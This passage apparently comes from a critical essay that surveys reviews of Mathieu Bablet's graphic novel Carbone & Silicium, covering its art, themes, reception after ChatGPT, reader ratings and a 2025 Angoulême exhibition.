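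The same reviewer finds the small heads and long necks of the people in those panels "slightly off-putting" at first, but grants that Bablet is consistent and has no other complaint about the art. Calvin Pitt, in *Elemental Response*, calls the figures lumpy and oddly shaped but doesn't mind. He observes that Bablet hasn't drawn the androids as "perfect gods" and that they look like the ordinary people around them.

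Pitt's view fits the opening chapters well. The shareholders order two attractive products, and if Bablet had drawn flawless bodies, readers would have seen Carbone and Silicium much as the shareholders do. The humans are just as lumpy, which also helps, because nobody can tell them from the machines by their looks. The style suits this story, though Bablet may simply like drawing people this way.

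Most of the praise, however, goes to the places and colours. Pieuvre's reviewer calls the colouring masterly. Zak Webber, in *Carbon and Silicon*, finds the landscapes richly detailed and the lighting subtle but intense. Silicium never argues much for staying in the physical world, so Bablet has to make the case by drawing a world that readers would also be sorry to leave, and the reviews suggest he succeeds.

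### Many ideas, few of them followed to the end

Reviewers disagree more about the book's subject. According to Pieuvre, it is above all the body, which houses the brain but also hinders thought through its animal urges and its mortality. Carbone has a similar view of the body. Silicium would presumably reply that his body gave him much of what he thinks about.

Moors Magazine reads the book as a story about the present. The reviewer considers this the best kind of science fiction, one that shows our own society from a slightly different angle, and credits Carbone, who isn't human, with many of the insights. Webber also notices the outsider's view of humanity but is less struck by it, because many science-fiction stories make such comparisons and people come out of them badly.

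A Goodreads reader complained that the androids never outgrow the stereotypes of our time. If the book is about us, that partly answers the complaint, since it would then have to show our stereotypes. But Bablet can't get full credit both for showing us ourselves and for imagining how a mind might think after 270 years, and he does the first much better.

The Slings and Arrows focuses more on the future. Its reviewer lists questions that Bablet raises, such as what will happen to tourism once people can visit any place in virtual reality, whether AI can extend human life, and whether something will replace humanity, but acknowledges that he doesn't discuss all of them in detail. Computable likewise says he touches on ethical and philosophical questions as the story jumps through time.

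Both reviewers like the book, but they identify its main weakness, which is that covering three centuries in one volume leaves little room to develop ideas. Sometimes Bablet can do without that development, as when the emptying Hong Kong airport shows the future of tourism better than a conversation would. This approach works less well for the politics of the collapse.

The blogger Nicholas Whyte liked the story as a whole, although he is no great fan of stories about humanlike robots. In *Carbone & Silicium, by Mathieu Bablet*, he writes that this one "somehow worked for me", but he doesn't explain why. His approval still carries some weight because he didn't choose the book, which a friend gave him for Christmas, or expect to enjoy it.

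The book is full of conversation, and Whyte warns that the story moves much more slowly than *Barbarella*, Jean-Claude Forest's 1960s comic about a woman adventuring through space. Webber calls it introspective and heavy on drama, and thinks Bablet balances theme and plot well. The occasional action chapter helps the pace, although Pitt finds the company's endless pursuit improbable. The Dutch reviewer finished the book in one sitting and apparently didn't find it slow.

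### Grim or hopeful

Whyte calls the book "thoughtful as well as grim" and says it is about humanity's gradual decline and the end of the world. The Slings and Arrows agrees that Bablet has little faith in people's ability to get out of a mess together, but finds that "hope is a constant feature".

The critics may have different survivors in mind. *The Slings and Arrows* reads the book's message as nature prevailing, which makes the flooded city almost a happy scene for the whales, though less so for the people who used to live there. Humanity does survive, so "the end of the world" is too strong, but *Elemental Response* describes humanity as merely continuing "in its own fumbling way".

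Pieuvre reports that civilisation is reborn, but still calls the story melancholy and treats the rebirth as one more turn of an old cycle.

Bablet is more hopeful on a small scale. Carbone and Silicium stay attached to each other for longer than any country in the book seems to last, and the village woman is content with her family and what they own. Whether this makes up for so much collapse depends on the reader.

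### After ChatGPT

The Dutch translation came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Computable's reviewer, writing in early 2023, began with the excitement about the chatbot and the common remark that AI had now truly arrived, along with all its ethical problems. Given that context, the reviewer called the book's publication a bull's-eye.

The timing was luck, since Bablet had finished the book more than two years before the chatbot came out. Both prizes also came before the chatbot, so neither jury was responding to it. But Bablet did anticipate roughly how developers train chatbots, because his androids learn about the world from everything people have written and put online.

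The ethical problems match less closely. Bablet's opening chapters are about how people treat androids, while much of the public argument in early 2023 was about how chatbots might harm people through false information, cheating at school or lost jobs. Chatbots had no bodies for shareholders to redesign, and few users thought chatbots could suffer.

Computable's reviewer soon moves on from ChatGPT to the broader question of whether any human society can work if every attempt ends in inequality and violence. Silicium could ask this about a world without computers. The review illustrates how news about AI can bring readers to a book that is largely about human beings.

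### Sales, readers and the museum

Ankama advertises the 2022 edition as the return of a "phenomenon", but neither Ankama nor the reviewers give a sales figure. The book probably sold respectably, since a publisher is unlikely to bring out a special edition of a failure less than two years after the first edition. It is impossible to say whether it matched the success of *Shangri-La*.

Goodreads users rate *Carbone & Silicium* higher than *Shangri-La*, which Bablet published four years earlier. It averages 4.20 out of 5 from 2,946 ratings, against 3.86 from 2,327. His first book, *La Belle Mort*, averages 3.25, and *Silent Jenny* averages 4.21. Bablet may well have improved with practice, but readers who disliked an early book are also less likely to try a later one, which would raise the later averages even if he hadn't.

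None of the reviewers discusses the afterword by Alain Damasio that RERO lists. Damasio later published *Vallée du silicium* (2024), a book of essays on Silicon Valley. Scholars don't seem to have given *Carbone & Silicium* much attention yet.

From January to November 2025, the comics museum in Angoulême held what it called the first major museum exhibition in France on science-fiction comics, with work by nearly 150 artists and writers. *Plus loin*, the press kit from the Cité internationale de la bande dessinée et de l'image, names Bablet among them and prints an image from *Carbone & Silicium* with its text on the newest generation. It doesn't analyse the book, but much of its description of that generation fits him: longer stories, the influence of manga and video games, and an open interest in politics and the environment.
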